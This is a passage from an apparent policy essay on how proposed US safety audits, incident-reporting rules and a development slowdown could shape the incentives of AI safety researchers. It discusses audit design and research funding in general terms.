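Politics could in turn give researchers reasons to develop such tests. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate's commerce committee, has proposed enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, according to The National Law Review. A draft House bill would have gone further and had licensed auditors judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophe were adequate. Transformer reported that the bill would also have given the American government's testing institute $100 million a year. If a company cannot release a model until an auditor is satisfied, it has a commercial reason to pay for research on deception or loss of control, even if its customers have never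 asked for such research.

Safety audits would change researchers' incentives without requiring them to accept any argument about the distant future. They could also have the same problems that safety benchmarks already have. Auditors with a deadline may prefer tests that are easy to score, and companies may learn to pass those tests without becoming safer. The best-qualified auditors are often safety researchers, so a sudden demand for audits could slow the research that the audits depend on.

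Congress could help more cheaply by obtaining information. Wiblin suggests asking companies to say under oath whether they have run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish. House Democrats have already asked five companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours. Outside researchers could use those records to study failures they cannot reproduce, and would not need approval from a company's communications staff to publish their papers.

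A law that slowed development would give slow research more time to finish. Grants and fellowships can relieve a researcher of the pressure of the next job application, but they do not postpone the date by which the world needs the result. Wiblin wants a slowdown while models are near human ability so that companies can test them and improve their methods. Even the ban proposed in October 2025 would depend on research, since it would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe. Its supporters would still have to interest those scientists in the problem.
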